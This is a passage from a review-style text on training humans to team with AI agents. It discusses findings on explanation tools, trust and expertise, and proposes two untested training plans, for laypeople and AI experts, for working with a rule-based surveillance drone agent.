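People who often used tools for explaining AI gained less understanding and less trust from the text than people who seldom used them. People who often used AI in general, however, gained more trust. They also seemed to gain more understanding, but the difference in understanding was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (q = 0.054).

The first result looks like a weaker form of expertise reversal, in which guidance helps experienced people less but doesn't harm them. It could also come from the rating scale, because frequent users of these tools already rated their understanding higher and had less room to raise their ratings. The second result is more worrying for training, because trust that rises without a clear gain in understanding can lead to over-reliance.

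Neither result is much evidence about AI experts. Truss and colleagues excluded people with doctorates, and 59% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high and suggests some were thinking of ordinary chatbots. Participants also only rated their understanding and trust, and did no task that tested whether the explanations improved their decisions.

Experts tend to ask for more detail. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), experts were more critical than novices of how complete an AI's explanations were, although the difference in overall ratings was not significant (p = 0.082). Participants with AI experience in the surveillance experiment also valued technical details, such as what information the agent received, but this does not show that the details improved their results.

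In interviews, 22 competitive gamers who already play and train with AI teammates said their training concentrated on skill at the game and neglected teamwork and understanding the AI. They considered cross-training essential. They are well placed to notice what their training leaves out, but interviews cannot show that cross-training would help them win. The role-swapping experiment with the drilling robot found a benefit, but the robot was also learning in that experiment.

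### Two training plans for one teammate

The two plans proposed below follow from the evidence, but nobody has tested them. Each would take about 15 minutes and prepare someone to fly with the surveillance agent that Bowers and colleagues used.

| | Plan for a layperson | Plan for an AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Read what the agent does not do | Name the system it seems to resemble and predict its behaviour on three maps |
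| Main message | It doesn't learn your preferences. After you send it to a point or tell it to hold, it stops planning its own route. | It follows hand-written rules and was not trained to maximize a score. It doesn't learn during the mission. |
| Where it may let you down | It flies to the nearest target that fits its priorities, even if a large cluster lies further away. | It passes up clusters that a score-maximizing agent might choose, and ignores a crowded quarter of the map unless it has at least seven more unknown targets than any other. |
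| Practice | Follow instructions to try each control mode, then explore freely | Check the predictions on maps where the agent and the familiar system would behave differently |
| Facts for both | Its aircraft withstands weapons better than yours, but it can't identify every weapon alone in four minutes. | The same |

Each line of the layperson's plan teaches something that changes what the player does. For example, if she knows that the agent stops planning after she sends it to a point, she will remember to give it a new task when it arrives. The plan leaves out how neural networks work, because this agent doesn't use one, and the formulas behind Auto mode, because they are too complex to use during play.

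Practice begins with instructions when a learner has to learn the mission and the agent at the same time. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues studied people who negotiated an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Early guidance on how to use the AI's help led to much more robust teamwork than letting people practise at their own pace. Someone who already knew the mission might need less of this guidance.

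The expert's plan starts with predict-then-check practice, and the trainer can skip whatever the expert predicts correctly. The expert can also read a page of technical details before the mission, but it should not stay on screen while she flies, because extra information slowed the skilled *Minecraft* players.

Both learners need the facts about the aircraft, which general knowledge of AI would not supply.

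Trainers should choose between the plans by what each learner already knows about the agent, not by job title. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* recommends assessing how far learners have developed instead of grouping them by year of study. Trainers could similarly ask learners a few questions about what the agent will do. A layperson who already knows that the agent doesn't learn could skip the line about this, while an engineer who expects it to learn would need that line.

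To test the proposal, researchers could randomly assign laypeople and AI experts to one plan or the other and compare their mission scores. If matching matters, each group should score higher with the plan written for it. If both groups do equally well with the layperson's plan, trainers can give it to everyone instead of writing two.
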